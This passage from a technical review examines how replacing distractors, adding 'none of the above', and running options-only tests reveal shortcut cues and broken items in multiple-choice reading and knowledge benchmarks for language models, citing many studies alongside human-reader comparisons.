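Gu and colleagues call the new options both "irrelevant" and "plausible", and both descriptions make sense. When the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", a diagnosis borrowed from another question is plausible until the reader sees the image. RACE questions usually reveal more about the answer, which is why people could answer 86.4% of the altered items without the passage. To measure use of the passage in the same way, a test maker would need options that are unrelated to the passage but still fit the question.

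Option order may account for part of the changes, because the researchers shuffled the options after replacing them. In a separate test, shuffling the original options lowered GPT-5's score without the image from 37.7% to 32.0% and raised its score with the image from 66.3% to 70.9%. Replacing all four distractors had much larger effects.

Borrowed options don't always make a test easier for a recent model. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, replaced the distractors in a Ukrainian exam for judges with correct answers to other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 79.2% to 74.6% when it was shown the question, and from 38.6% to 16.8% when it wasn't. The new options are true statements of law, so the model may sometimes have chosen a true statement that didn't answer the question.

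Ovcharov points out that a score this far below chance is as exploitable as one above chance, because a test-taker could avoid the kind of option the model tends to choose.

### "None of the above" in place of a distractor

"None of the above" has no connection to the passage, but it differs from other unrelated options because whether it is right depends on the rest of the list. It can replace either a distractor or the key:

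| Where did Mara miss her connection? | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gothenburg; Stockholm; Copenhagen; Malmö | Gothenburg |
| Distractor replaced | Gothenburg; Stockholm; Copenhagen; None of the above | Gothenburg |
| Key replaced | Stockholm; Copenhagen; Malmö; None of the above | None of the above |

Replacing a distractor with "none of the above" is an option swap in the sense used here, but replacing the key is not, because it changes the right answer and requires the reader to reject every other option. Both versions need a model that sees the options together.

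Tam and colleagues tested both versions on MMLU questions, again with 28 language models. They told the models to reason step by step before answering. The average scores were:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% |
| "None of the above" replaces a random distractor | 67.4% |
| "None of the above" replaces the key | 35.0% |

All 28 models scored lower when "none of the above" replaced a distractor, by 6.4 points on average. A model that ignored the new option would have had only three options to choose from and should have scored higher, so the models must sometimes have chosen "none of the above" even though the right answer was available. The loss was small compared with the 38.8 points lost when "none of the above" replaced the right answer.

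*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) combines the two versions in one test. It removes one option at random from each question and adds "None of the above" at the end. In a four-option question, it removes the key a quarter of the time and a distractor the rest of the time.

They applied it to six benchmarks, mainly tests of knowledge and common sense, and tested 18 open-weight models. The prompts contained five worked examples, so that for most models "none of the above" would be a right answer in at least one. Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%, with losses ranging from 7.3 to 19.7 points.

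Combining the versions makes this drop hard to interpret. If Tam and colleagues' average losses applied to a four-option test, about two thirds of the total drop would come from the quarter of questions whose correct answer was removed. A WiCkeD score therefore mostly measures how well a model notices that the right answer is missing. Adding the new option at the end also moves some of the other options to new letters, which could affect the result.

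Asking models to reason step by step didn't remove the drop. On three versions of MMLU, 14 of the models lost an average of 5.6 points when they answered directly and 5.2 points when they reasoned first. Two models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points with step-by-step reasoning.

### When "none of the above" replaces the right answer

Removing the correct option can make an item invalid if the next-best option becomes a reasonable answer. One example from Tam and colleagues asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and one distractor is "an embryo". Without "a fetus", a reader could reasonably choose "an embryo" instead of "none of the above".

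The researchers used GPT-4o to exclude such questions, but on a sample of 200 its judgments matched human ones only 72.4% of the time. Elhady and colleagues trained a BERT model to find questions that ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one, and left those unchanged. These questions made up about 20% of each version of MMLU.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". Only 68 questions remained after a clinician checked each one. Without this check, the test could have counted many defensible answers as errors.

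On those 68 questions, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini. Four models without special training in reasoning lost between 26.5 and 38.2 percentage points. The sample is small, but invalid items probably don't explain these drops.

Exams with "none of the above" as an option are also harder for people. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when that option was correct. The models lost about twice as many points on average, but the models and students answered different questions, so the two drops aren't directly comparable.

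Memorisation could explain some of the models' losses. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, argue that a model can recall a familiar answer only if it is still among the options. They replaced the correct answer in 13,346 MMLU questions and in 950 questions from a private university entrance exam. The average relative drop in score was 57% on MMLU, which is public, and 50% on the private exam. The larger drop on MMLU fits their explanation, but it could also arise because the two tests contain different questions. The large drop on the private exam suggests that memorised questions aren't the main cause.

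They also argue that models lose less on translated questions, which are less likely to have appeared in training data. Their figures don't support this. The relative drop on MMLU averaged about 57% in the original English and 58% in the Spanish translation.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn during training that "none of the above" is rarely right, which may lead some models to avoid it. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 66% to 9% on the English MMLU questions, far below chance. The option's wording also affects accuracy. When Tam and colleagues tried four versions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy ranged from 37.6% with "Answer not found" to 49.4% with a phrase stating that no option was correct.

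But models don't always avoid "None of the above". In the medical exams that Ram and Qian used, ChatGPT chose it 77% of the time when it was the correct answer and 37% when it wasn't. Those questions included the option from the start, so their writers may have chosen wrong options that worked with it.

### Do models choose the least wrong option?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, propose that a language model picks the best of the options without judging the others to be wrong. A model that does this could choose Gothenburg every time and still accept Malmö if Gothenburg were missing.

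To test this, they selected questions that a model answered correctly with the options in every possible order. They then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and, in another test, replaced the correct option with "None of the above". The table gives the results, in percent, for MMLU questions asked without worked examples.

| Test | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the right option as true | 95.1 | 97.2 |
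| Rejects a wrong option as false | 73.0 | 41.7 |
| Chooses "None of the above" when it replaces the key | 60.3 | 22.6 |

The models had reliably chosen the right option over these wrong ones, but they often accepted a wrong one when it appeared alone. This is good evidence that choosing the right option doesn't mean a model would reject the others. But a general tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of the result, especially for Llama 3 70B.

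Wang and colleagues also took questions that the models had answered incorrectly and asked the models to select every option that could be right. On MMLU, GPT-4o included the right answer 89.9% of the time and its earlier wrong answer 90.8% of the time. It seems to have considered both correct, but the researchers don't report how many options it selected in total, and a model that selected every option would score 100% on both measures.

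In their last test, they replaced the wrong option that a model had chosen with meaningless text and asked the question again. The models then chose the right answer 30.9% to 58.0% of the time. A model that ignored the meaningless option and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. The higher results suggest that the right answer had often been the model's second choice, but the lower ones are no better than guessing.

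More recent work on video questions supports the hypothesis. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that six models were almost as confident in their choice after the right answer was removed from the list. They gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero and chose a distractor with high confidence.

Other results suggest that models don't always answer by comparing the options. In the experiment by Tam and colleagues, replacing the key lowered accuracy by 66.3% in business ethics but by 18% in college mathematics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem before looking at the options, then notice that it is missing. Questions about business ethics more often require comparing the options. The smaller losses of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in the medical test also fit this explanation, since reasoning models may work out their own answer first.

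How close the wrong options are to being right also makes a large difference. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three models that return a probability for each option, including Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The only right option was "none of the above". When the other options were random, the models chose "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of cases.

The models did worse with each question's own distractors. On HotpotQA, where they had to find paragraphs that supported an answer, they chose "none of the above" in 79% to 88% of cases. On a legal dataset, where they had to say which articles of a human rights convention a state had violated, they chose it in only 7% to 37%. The legal task may exaggerate the problem, because a model that names an article may be disagreeing with the court's ruling rather than picking the least wrong option.

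## What models can answer from the options alone

Swapping in new wrong options can make the correct one stand out for reasons unrelated to the passage. An options-only test checks for this by hiding the passage and the question and comparing the model's accuracy with chance.

The table shows how three sets of distractors for the question "Why did Mara travel to Oslo?" would look to someone who saw only the options. The correct answer is "Because her brother was ill".

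| Distractors | What sets the key apart |
|---|---|
| Original: To attend a wedding; To start a new job; To buy an oven | Only the key begins with "because" |
| Rewritten: Because her oven was broken; Because her job was new; Because her friend was married | Nothing obvious |
| Copied from the passage: a baker from Lund, took; the early train to; missed her connection in | Only the key is a complete phrase |

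Rewriting the wrong options removes a cue that the original item contained, while copying fragments from the passage replaces that cue with another. A model's accuracy on the complete items may not show which has happened. Every swapped test therefore needs to be run with the options alone, and so do the original items.

With fine-tuned encoder models, experimenters usually train a fresh copy on the options alone before they test it. The result measures how much a model can learn from the options, but not whether a model relies on the same cues when it has the whole item.

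To compare tests with different chance levels, suppose a model knew the key in a share s of the items and guessed in the rest. Its accuracy would be A = s + (1 − s)c, where c is the chance level, so

s = (A − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, an options-only accuracy of 40% gives s = 0.20. Real models lean towards some options without being certain, so s is only a common scale for comparing results.

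### Early results with encoder models

In their 2019 experiments, Si and colleagues also trained BERT on items with the passage, the question or both removed. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| BERT's training | MCTest (160 stories) | MCTest (500 stories) | RACE (middle school) | RACE (high school) | MCScript | MCScript2.0 | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete items | 74.7 | 69.3 | 75.6 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 62.8 |
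| No question | 61.7 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 84.5 | 80.2 | 62.2 |
| No passage | 38.7 | 38.7 | 48.1 | 51.5 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 41.9 |
| Options only | 31.8 | 38.3 | 41.9 | 45.3 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 41.5 |
| Always the longest option | 34.6 | 35.0 | 29.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 34.3 |
| Chance level | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

From the options alone, BERT scored 45.3% on high school RACE and 72.5% on MCScript. A test taker would be expected to get the same scores by knowing the answers to 27% of the RACE items and 45% of the MCScript items and guessing the rest. Always picking the longest option scored only 29.2% and 55.0%, so BERT must have learned other cues too. These may include stock phrases, since the models that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on RACE were strongly biased toward options such as "all the above".

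The 2019 paper says the test items were unmodified, but the later AdvRACE paper describes the same method as removing text in both training and testing. Either way, BERT could not learn during training how to use the removed text.

On the smaller part of MCTest, BERT scored 31.8% from the options alone, while the longest-option rule scored 34.6%. This is an exception to Si and colleagues' conclusion that BERT did much better than the rule in every case. With only 280 training questions, BERT probably had too few examples to learn subtler cues.

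When only the passage is removed, a model can still check which option suits the question. On high school RACE, BERT scored 51.5% without the passage, or 26.5 points above chance. With the question removed too, it still scored 20.3 points above chance, so most of its above-chance accuracy came from the options alone.

Berzak and colleagues ran both tests with RoBERTa on RACE and OneStopQA, the dataset they wrote under their STARC rules. They also asked people to guess the answers without seeing the passage. The table gives accuracy in percent.

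| Reader | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, question and options | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa, options only | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| People, question and options | about 39 | about 32 |
| Chance level | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Without the passage, RoBERTa could guess 47% of the RACE answers and 37% of the OneStopQA answers. The gap between the datasets shrinks from 9.9 points to 5.3 when the question is removed too. The STARC rules therefore seem to have reduced both the cues in the options and the link between the question and the correct answer.

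People and RoBERTa mostly succeeded on different questions. Both guessed correctly on 18% of the RACE questions and 12% of the OneStopQA questions. Two unrelated guessers with the same success rates would both be right about as often, on roughly 18.5% and 12%. Human readers checking the questions would therefore miss many of the cues a model can learn.

One model's score from the options alone is also a minimum estimate of the cues they contain. On high school RACE, RoBERTa reached 40.9% from the options alone, 4.4 points less than BERT, although RoBERTa is much better on complete items.

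### Human-written keys beside machine-made distractors

AdvRACE provides the clearest evidence that a swap can add cues. Si and colleagues replaced teachers' distractors either with phrases extracted from the passage or with options written by a model. They then trained RoBERTa on the options alone, using the same kind of distractor in training as in the test. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of the RoBERTa model that was given complete items but had been trained only on the original ones.

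| Distractors in the test | Options only, trained on the same kind | Complete items, trained on originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.8% | 83.7% |
| Extracted from the passage | 73.8% | 48.8% |
| Written by a model | 83.7% | 68.9% |

On both swapped tests, the model given only the options scored higher than the one given the passage and question too. With model-written distractors, the options-only model also matched RoBERTa's 83.7% on complete original items. On the common scale, s rose from 20% with the original distractors to 65% with extracted ones and 78% with model-written ones.

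Si and colleagues attribute these scores to statistical cues in the options but don't identify the cues. The most likely cause is a difference in style. Teachers wrote both the correct answers and the original wrong options, so the two had roughly the same style. After the swap, each question had a correct answer written by a teacher and three wrong options produced by a machine.

RoBERTa scores each option separately and can't compare them, so the cue it uses must appear within a single option. Extracted phrases such as the fragment about the skateboard park contain such a cue, because a teacher would be unlikely to write them as answers. Model-written options are more fluent, but RoBERTa identified them even more reliably.

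Length alone probably doesn't explain this. With model-written distractors, the average option became 0.6 words shorter. The correct answers did not change, so the distractors must have become about 0.8 words shorter on average.

Another possible cause is that UniLM, the model that wrote these distractors, had learned from teachers' wrong answers and so may have produced especially typical ones, with more of the words and themes that mark a distractor in RACE. One test would be to have the same model write the correct answers too. If options-only accuracy stayed high, the cue would lie in how the model writes wrong answers rather than in machine style generally.

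A difference in style helps a model only if it has learned which style goes with the key. In the original training items, human-sounding options were wrong three times out of four, like any others, so training did not teach RoBERTa to score them higher. When machine-made distractors first appeared in the test, RoBERTa could have detected that they were unusual, but nothing in its training linked that to being wrong. Training on swapped items teaches that link, because every machine-made option in them is wrong.

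This explains how the same distractors could lower one model's accuracy and make the correct answer easy for another to find. It also means that the new cue did not reduce RoBERTa's drop in accuracy from 83.7% to 48.8% on complete items. A language model may learn such a link with much less training, because a few worked examples in the prompt can show it what right answers look like.

### Language models without the question

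Researchers now usually show a language model all the options together, so it can also look for the correct answer by comparing them (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*).

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested how well four open-weight models could answer from the options alone. The models were Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the small Phi-2. The three tests had no passages, so only the question was removed. They were MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description of an everyday situation continues). The prompts included 5 to 25 worked examples, also without questions.

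Given only the options, models scored significantly higher than the baseline of always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline. Larger versions of Llama 2 did better than smaller ones.

The researchers first checked whether the models had memorised the tests. They gave a model the question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options or with no options at all, and asked for the letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the scores barely exceeded the baseline in a single case. Memorised letters are therefore an unlikely explanation. The checks are weaker evidence against a model remembering the wording of the right answer, because such a model would score poorly on all three but could still recognise the answer in a normal list.

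They then tested whether the models simply preferred certain options. A model saw one option at a time, without the question, and judged it true or false. To compare this with choosing from a list, the researchers converted the judgments into a score:

| Options the model calls true | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Some, but not the key | 0 |
| n options, including the key | 1/n |

If a model called both Gothenburg and Malmö true, it would score 0.5, since it would have to guess between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all the options together, so they must have gained something from comparing options, such as noticing that one number is even and the others are odd.

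On HellaSwag, by contrast, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better when they judged the options one at a time, which suggests that the cue lies in each option's own wording. HellaSwag is the only one of the three tests that, like AdvRACE, combines human-written keys with model-written distractors. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the difference in style between keys and distractors explains why options-only scores were highest on HellaSwag.

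A further experiment in the 2024 paper supports this explanation. The researchers trained T5-Large, an older and weaker model, on the options alone, and it scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but barely above the baseline on ARC. HellaSwag evidently contains a cue that a model can learn from the training items. The language models' success on ARC more likely came from knowledge they had before seeing any ARC questions.

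### Working out the missing question

A model with enough knowledge can sometimes reconstruct the question from the options. In one ARC item, the options are a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. Mixtral guessed that the question was which item is most likely to be biodegradable, and chose the apple core. The real question was which would decay fastest.

*Artifacts or Abduction* studied this ability by having each model write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to the ordinary options-only score. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did better with their own question than with a random one from the test, so the invented questions contained useful information.

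The two methods often, but far from always, succeeded on the same items. Their agreement averaged 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models may therefore reconstruct the question in some cases and rely on something else in the rest.

The researchers also compared Llama 2's invented questions with the originals on ARC. Of the 50 correctly answered items they examined, 43 had an option that answered the invented question. In 42% of those 43, the invented question had the same meaning as the original. None matched in a similar sample of incorrectly answered items. For example, given aluminium, copper, plastic and water, Llama 2 asked which was the best conductor of electricity and chose copper. The original question asked which was least likely to let electricity flow.

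In another sample of 100 items, 28 of the invented questions matched the original, and a person who answered them always chose the original item's correct option. Another 57 were answerable but different, and on these the person scored 29.3%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Inventing a related question therefore helped little unless it was very close to the real one.

Newer models answer correctly from the options alone more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA (a set of graduate-level questions). GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering raised options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy only slightly.

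The researchers read 180 reasoning traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B, half from right answers and half from wrong ones. They found five strategies:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Choosing "need energy to survive" because it is true of all living things |
| Eliminating false options | Rejecting an option because spiders don't eat grass |
| Noticing patterns | Observing that three options are non-renewable resources |
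| Inferring the question | Deciding that the question is about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | Choosing 1.5 because it looks like the messiest number |

When models tried to infer the missing question on ARC, their guess matched the original in 83% of cases where they answered correctly and 9% where they answered incorrectly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. On ARC, shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in correct ones, so they can't account for most of the correct answers.

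A reasoning trace may not describe how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues ran several checks. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. The researchers also altered 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct option or making it false, and the models always mentioned the change or switched their answer. These results make the traces useful evidence, but they don't prove that the stated reasons caused the choice. The researchers also can't rule out that some models had seen the questions in training, although no question that a model inferred from the options was identical to the original.

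Inferring the question helps a model less in a reading test. If the options are Gothenburg, Stockholm, Copenhagen and Malmö, a model could easily guess that the question asks where something happened, but it would still need the passage to know that Mara missed her connection in Gothenburg. Recalling facts and eliminating false options are part of what a science test measures, but they let a model answer a reading test without reading the passage.

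### How common the shortcuts are

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) present *BenchMarker*, a set of tools that uses language models to look for faults in multiple-choice tests. They try to distinguish answers based on crude cues from answers reached by inferring the question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each item from the options alone and guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut if their majority answer is correct but the guessed question doesn't match the original. GPT-5 judges whether the questions match, and it agreed with human judgments 82% of the time.

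This distinction makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The models could answer 83% of its questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. The rate was about 12% on MMLU, 23% on SocialIQA and 31% on HellaSwag.

Even these rates include lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would choose the key with probability

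3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

A rate of 12% on MMLU is therefore not clear evidence of shortcuts. For SocialIQA, which has three options, the same calculation gives 26%, slightly more than the measured rate. HellaSwag's 31% is about twice the rate expected by chance, which is consistent with the difference in style between its correct and wrong options.

Balepur and colleagues also compared the accuracy of ten models on items with and without a shortcut, this time with the question included, to see whether the shortcuts helped. Averaged over the 12 tests, accuracy was 73% with a shortcut and 77% without. The difference disappeared when they pooled all the items, and on Super GPQA accuracy was higher with a shortcut, at 53% against 47%. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models.

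These comparisons involve different questions, so they don't measure how much a shortcut helps on any one item. The results change when the comparison includes every item that a model can answer from the options, whether or not it inferred the question. Models were much more accurate on those items, perhaps because questions that are easy to reconstruct are also easy to answer.

BenchMarker's results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, are particularly relevant to option swaps because language models wrote the distractors. Average accuracy was 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the shortcut rate was 12% on both. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so luck would produce a rate of only about 3%. The 12% rate is therefore stronger evidence of shortcuts in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU.

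With the new distractors, the share of items with implausible distractors also rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, the correct answer to one item is that an atomic number changes by "zero", and a new distractor is "does not change", which means the same thing.

### Making the key and the distractors alike

The same writer or process should produce both the key and the distractors. Otherwise, a model can learn to recognise who or what wrote each option. The results from AdvRACE and HellaSwag support this rule, and the 2024 paper also recommends it for new datasets.

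Drawing all the options from the same pool, as in the image experiment by Chao and colleagues, has a similar effect if the pool supplies correct answers and distractors in balanced proportions.

An option swap makes the rule harder to follow because the key has to stay the same. If a language model writes the new distractors, one solution is to have it also paraphrase the key and the original distractors. Both versions of the test would then use the paraphrased key, so they would still differ only in their distractors. Someone would have to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

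Models could find the key in RACE from the options alone well above chance, even though teachers wrote all the options, probably because people phrase right and wrong answers differently. Berzak and colleagues therefore added rules about the options as a set. The four options should either all have similar phrasing or all differ. If one has to stand out, it should be the key no more often than any of the distractors. The options should also have similar lengths, and in OneStopQA the four types average between 6.9 and 8.1 words.

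Options with similar wording can still differ in content in ways that reveal the answer. One ARC item asks which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with "gas stove", it chose the glass bottle. Keeping the car engine and replacing some of the kitchen items with objects from elsewhere could remove the same cue.

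Berzak and colleagues also tested their questions on people before finishing the dataset. Participants guessed each answer from the question and options, then read the paragraph and answered again. If more than 60% guessed correctly before reading, the researchers marked the question for revision. Since people and models find different cues, test makers should also run the options-only test with a trained model.

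## Separating shortcuts from harder or broken questions

Swapping the wrong options can lower a model's accuracy for three reasons. The question may no longer have exactly one right answer, it may have become harder but still fair, or the model may have relied on a cue that the swap removed or reversed. The drop is evidence of a shortcut only in the third case.

For example, a test might ask "Why did Mara travel to Oslo?", with the key "Because her brother was ill" and the distractors "To attend a wedding", "To start a new job" and "To buy an oven". The table gives three possible replacements for "To attend a wedding".

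| New distractor | What changes | Why accuracy might fall |
|---|---|---|
| To see Nils | A second option is a fair answer | The item is broken |
| To visit her father, who was ill | The reader has to remember who was ill | The item is harder |
| Because her oven was broken | The key is no longer the only option beginning with "because" | The model has lost a cue |

A single replacement can also do two of these things. "Because her father was ill" would both require closer reading and remove the cue.

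### Checking for broken items

The usual check is to have people answer a sample of the new items. For AdvRACE, Si and colleagues had professional annotators answer 50 random items from each version of the test. Annotators could mark an item as unanswerable but had to say why, for example because it had several correct options. They judged 49 of the 50 items valid when the distractors were phrases extracted from the passage, and the same number when a model wrote the distractors.

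A sample of 50 can't show that only 2% of the whole test is broken. The range of plausible values is the 95% confidence interval. Its lower limit is the share of valid items, p, at which a random sample would contain 49 or 50 valid items only 2.5% of the time:

50 × p⁴⁹ × (1 − p) + p⁵⁰ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.894, and a similar calculation puts the upper limit at 99.9%. The share of broken items could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about one in ten.

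RoBERTa lost 34.9 points on the extracted distractors. Even if 10.6% of the items were broken and every one of them turned a right answer into a wrong one, 24.3 points of that drop would remain unexplained. The check gives much weaker support for the result with model-written distractors, where RoBERTa lost 14.8 points and only 4.2 would remain in the same worst case.

An attack that Si and colleagues rejected shows why people need to check that altered items can still be answered. A program paraphrased the passages' sentences and left the options unchanged. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, which could have been mistaken for a weakness in the model. But annotators found 15 of 50 sampled items unanswerable, 13 of them because the paraphrase had lost key information. Having about 30% of the items broken is enough to explain the drop.

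The confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for faults the annotators missed. An annotator who spots the keyed answer may not check whether another option is also correct. A larger sample would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix this problem. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of items are broken, a test maker needs to check about 150 items and find no faults, because 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.05.

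### Faults that were there before the swap

Berzak and colleagues tested validity more directly by showing three online readers each item with its passage and asking whether it had one correct answer, several or none. They sampled 648 RACE items and counted an item as invalid only if all three readers agreed that it did not have exactly one correct answer. By this standard, 8.0% of middle school items and 22.5% of high school items were invalid, for an overall rate of 18.3%. In OneStopQA, their own dataset, 3.4% of items were invalid.

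Lai and colleagues had estimated that 5.5% of RACE items were invalid, and the AdvRACE annotators found no invalid items among 50 originals. If 18.3% of RACE items were invalid, the chance that a random sample of 50 would contain none is about 1 in 25,000. The AdvRACE annotators must have applied a more lenient standard, probably because their main task was to answer the questions. Their 98% is therefore best read relative to the 100% they gave the original items.

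*EMBRACE* (Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye, 2023), a later and even stricter study, examined 3,424 items from the high school part of the RACE test. One annotator with experience teaching English did most of the annotation, and all three researchers discussed the difficult cases. Only 200 items had no problems, and 1,326 had no severe problems.

Those numbers overstate RACE's problems for option swaps, where faults in the options matter most. Many of the faults are missing spaces, spelling mistakes or bad punctuation, and 2,160 items fell short of the top category only because of their passages. Zyrianova and colleagues found overlapping options in 283 items (8.3%) and a mismatch between the passage and the options in 41.

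Faults already in an item can make accuracy rise or fall after a swap. If one of the original distractors was also correct, replacing it repairs the item, and accuracy may rise for that reason alone. If the key was already doubtful, a better-supported new option may draw a careful reader away from it. A test maker should therefore have people judge both versions of each item and report results for the items that are valid in both.

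Faulty items also limit the score a perfect reader could expect. Berzak and colleagues estimated this ceiling by giving each valid item a score of 1 and each invalid item the chance of guessing the answer marked correct from among the options that readers considered correct. The estimate for RACE was 88.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B's reported score of about 91% is higher, so the estimate may be too low, or the model may have learned which of two defensible answers RACE's writers tend to prefer. In the second case, a swap would easily overturn some of its correct answers even if it had not misread the passage.

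### Comparing models with people

Swaps that make items harder or break them should lower people's scores too, so an unchanged human score is evidence against both explanations. The table shows the accuracy of people who were given the complete items.

| Swap | Sample | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases extracted from the passage (Si and colleagues) | 50 items per version | 100% | 95.9% |
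| Distractors written by a model (Si and colleagues) | 50 items per version | 100% | 93.9% |
| Answers to other questions about images (Chao and colleagues) | 1,000 items, three people each | 88.4% | 84.1% |
| Magnet options (Lin and colleagues) | 10 items per version, 20 people | 90% | 94% |

The first two rows show small drops in small samples. The percentages are consistent with 47 and 46 correct answers out of 49 valid items. For 47 out of 49, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to nearly 100%, so the extracted phrases may have lowered human accuracy by as much as 14 points or not at all. Si and colleagues examined the wrong answers and attributed them to ordinary misreading unrelated to the swap. But a tempting distractor makes ordinary misreading more likely, so it is hard to tell whether the swap contributed to these errors.

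They also point out that these scores are above the 73.3% that online workers scored on RACE in 2017. The better comparison is with the 100% that their own annotators scored on the original items, because scores depend heavily on who is tested. In the experiments by Berzak and colleagues, people scored 74.8% on RACE online and 84.7% in a laboratory.

The image experiment has the largest sample. People lost 4.3 points, but they also had seven options instead of four, which Chao and colleagues think is the likely cause. Guessing accounts for only part of the drop. If people knew the answer to 84.5% of the questions and guessed the rest, they would score 88.4% with four options and 86.7% with seven. The other 2.6 points probably come from harder or ambiguous options. Their neural network lost 13.7 points on the same change of options, even after retraining, which is 9.4 points more than people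 lost.

The people tested by Lin and colleagues scored four points higher on questions with magnet options, but the ten altered questions were different from the ten unaltered ones and may simply have been easier. Their 94% accuracy on the altered questions is still informative. It means they chose magnet options at most 6% of the time, whereas RoBERTa-large chose "A, B and C" on at least 54.9% of the RACE test. Ten questions are few, but the selection of questions is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

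An unchanged human score is strong evidence only if the sample is large, the same kind of people answer both versions, and the original items are not too easy for them. People who get every original item right could find the new items harder, take longer over them and still score 100%, so it helps to record response times.

Questions that are harder for people are not always harder for models. Tang and colleagues compared the two on GRE questions in which the reader fills one, two or three blanks in a text. More blanks made the questions significantly harder for a small group of five student testers, but the models' scores showed no clear decline. Testing an altered item on people can therefore establish that it is still fair, but not how much harder it has become for a model.

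Models also cannot replace the human readers. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared simulated readers with real ones on 502 reading items. The rates at which the two groups chose each distractor had a correlation of only 0.315. The correlation was 0.086 for how well each distractor separated weaker readers from stronger ones.

### Changing difficulty and cues separately

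A series of swaps can reveal more than a single swap. The experimenter starts with distractors that are easy to reject and replaces them, step by step, with ones closer to the correct answer. If accuracy falls a little at each step for both people and models, the questions are probably just getting harder. A sudden fall at the step where the wording or length changes suggests that the earlier wording or length was a cue to the answer.

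*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) uses a related design. The researchers added plausible distractors to ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, making versions with 15 and then 20 options without changing the question itself. With each increase, activity in the model's last layer became concentrated in fewer units. A steady trend over three levels is less likely to be an accident than a single difference between two versions. But adding options also lowers the score expected from guessing, from 10% to 6.7% and then 5%, so replacing options is better than adding them when comparing accuracy.

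The series works best when it varies the suspected cue and the difficulty independently. Here are four possible distractors for "What went wrong on Mara's journey?", whose key is "She failed to catch her second train":

| | All words from the passage | No words from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't describe a problem | Took the early train to Oslo | Set off at dawn |
| Describes a plausible problem | Missed the early train to Oslo | Overslept and set off late |

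A model that looks for matching words will have trouble with both options on the left, while one that understands the passage but reads carelessly will have more trouble with the bottom row. If only "Missed the early train to Oslo" misleads a model, the error probably depends on the combination of matching words and a plausible meaning.

### Looking at individual answers

Overall accuracy hides which answers changed. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly before a swap and 72 afterwards:

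| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the swap | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before the swap | 2 | 18 |

The flip share is the proportion of previously correct items that the model now gets wrong, here 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

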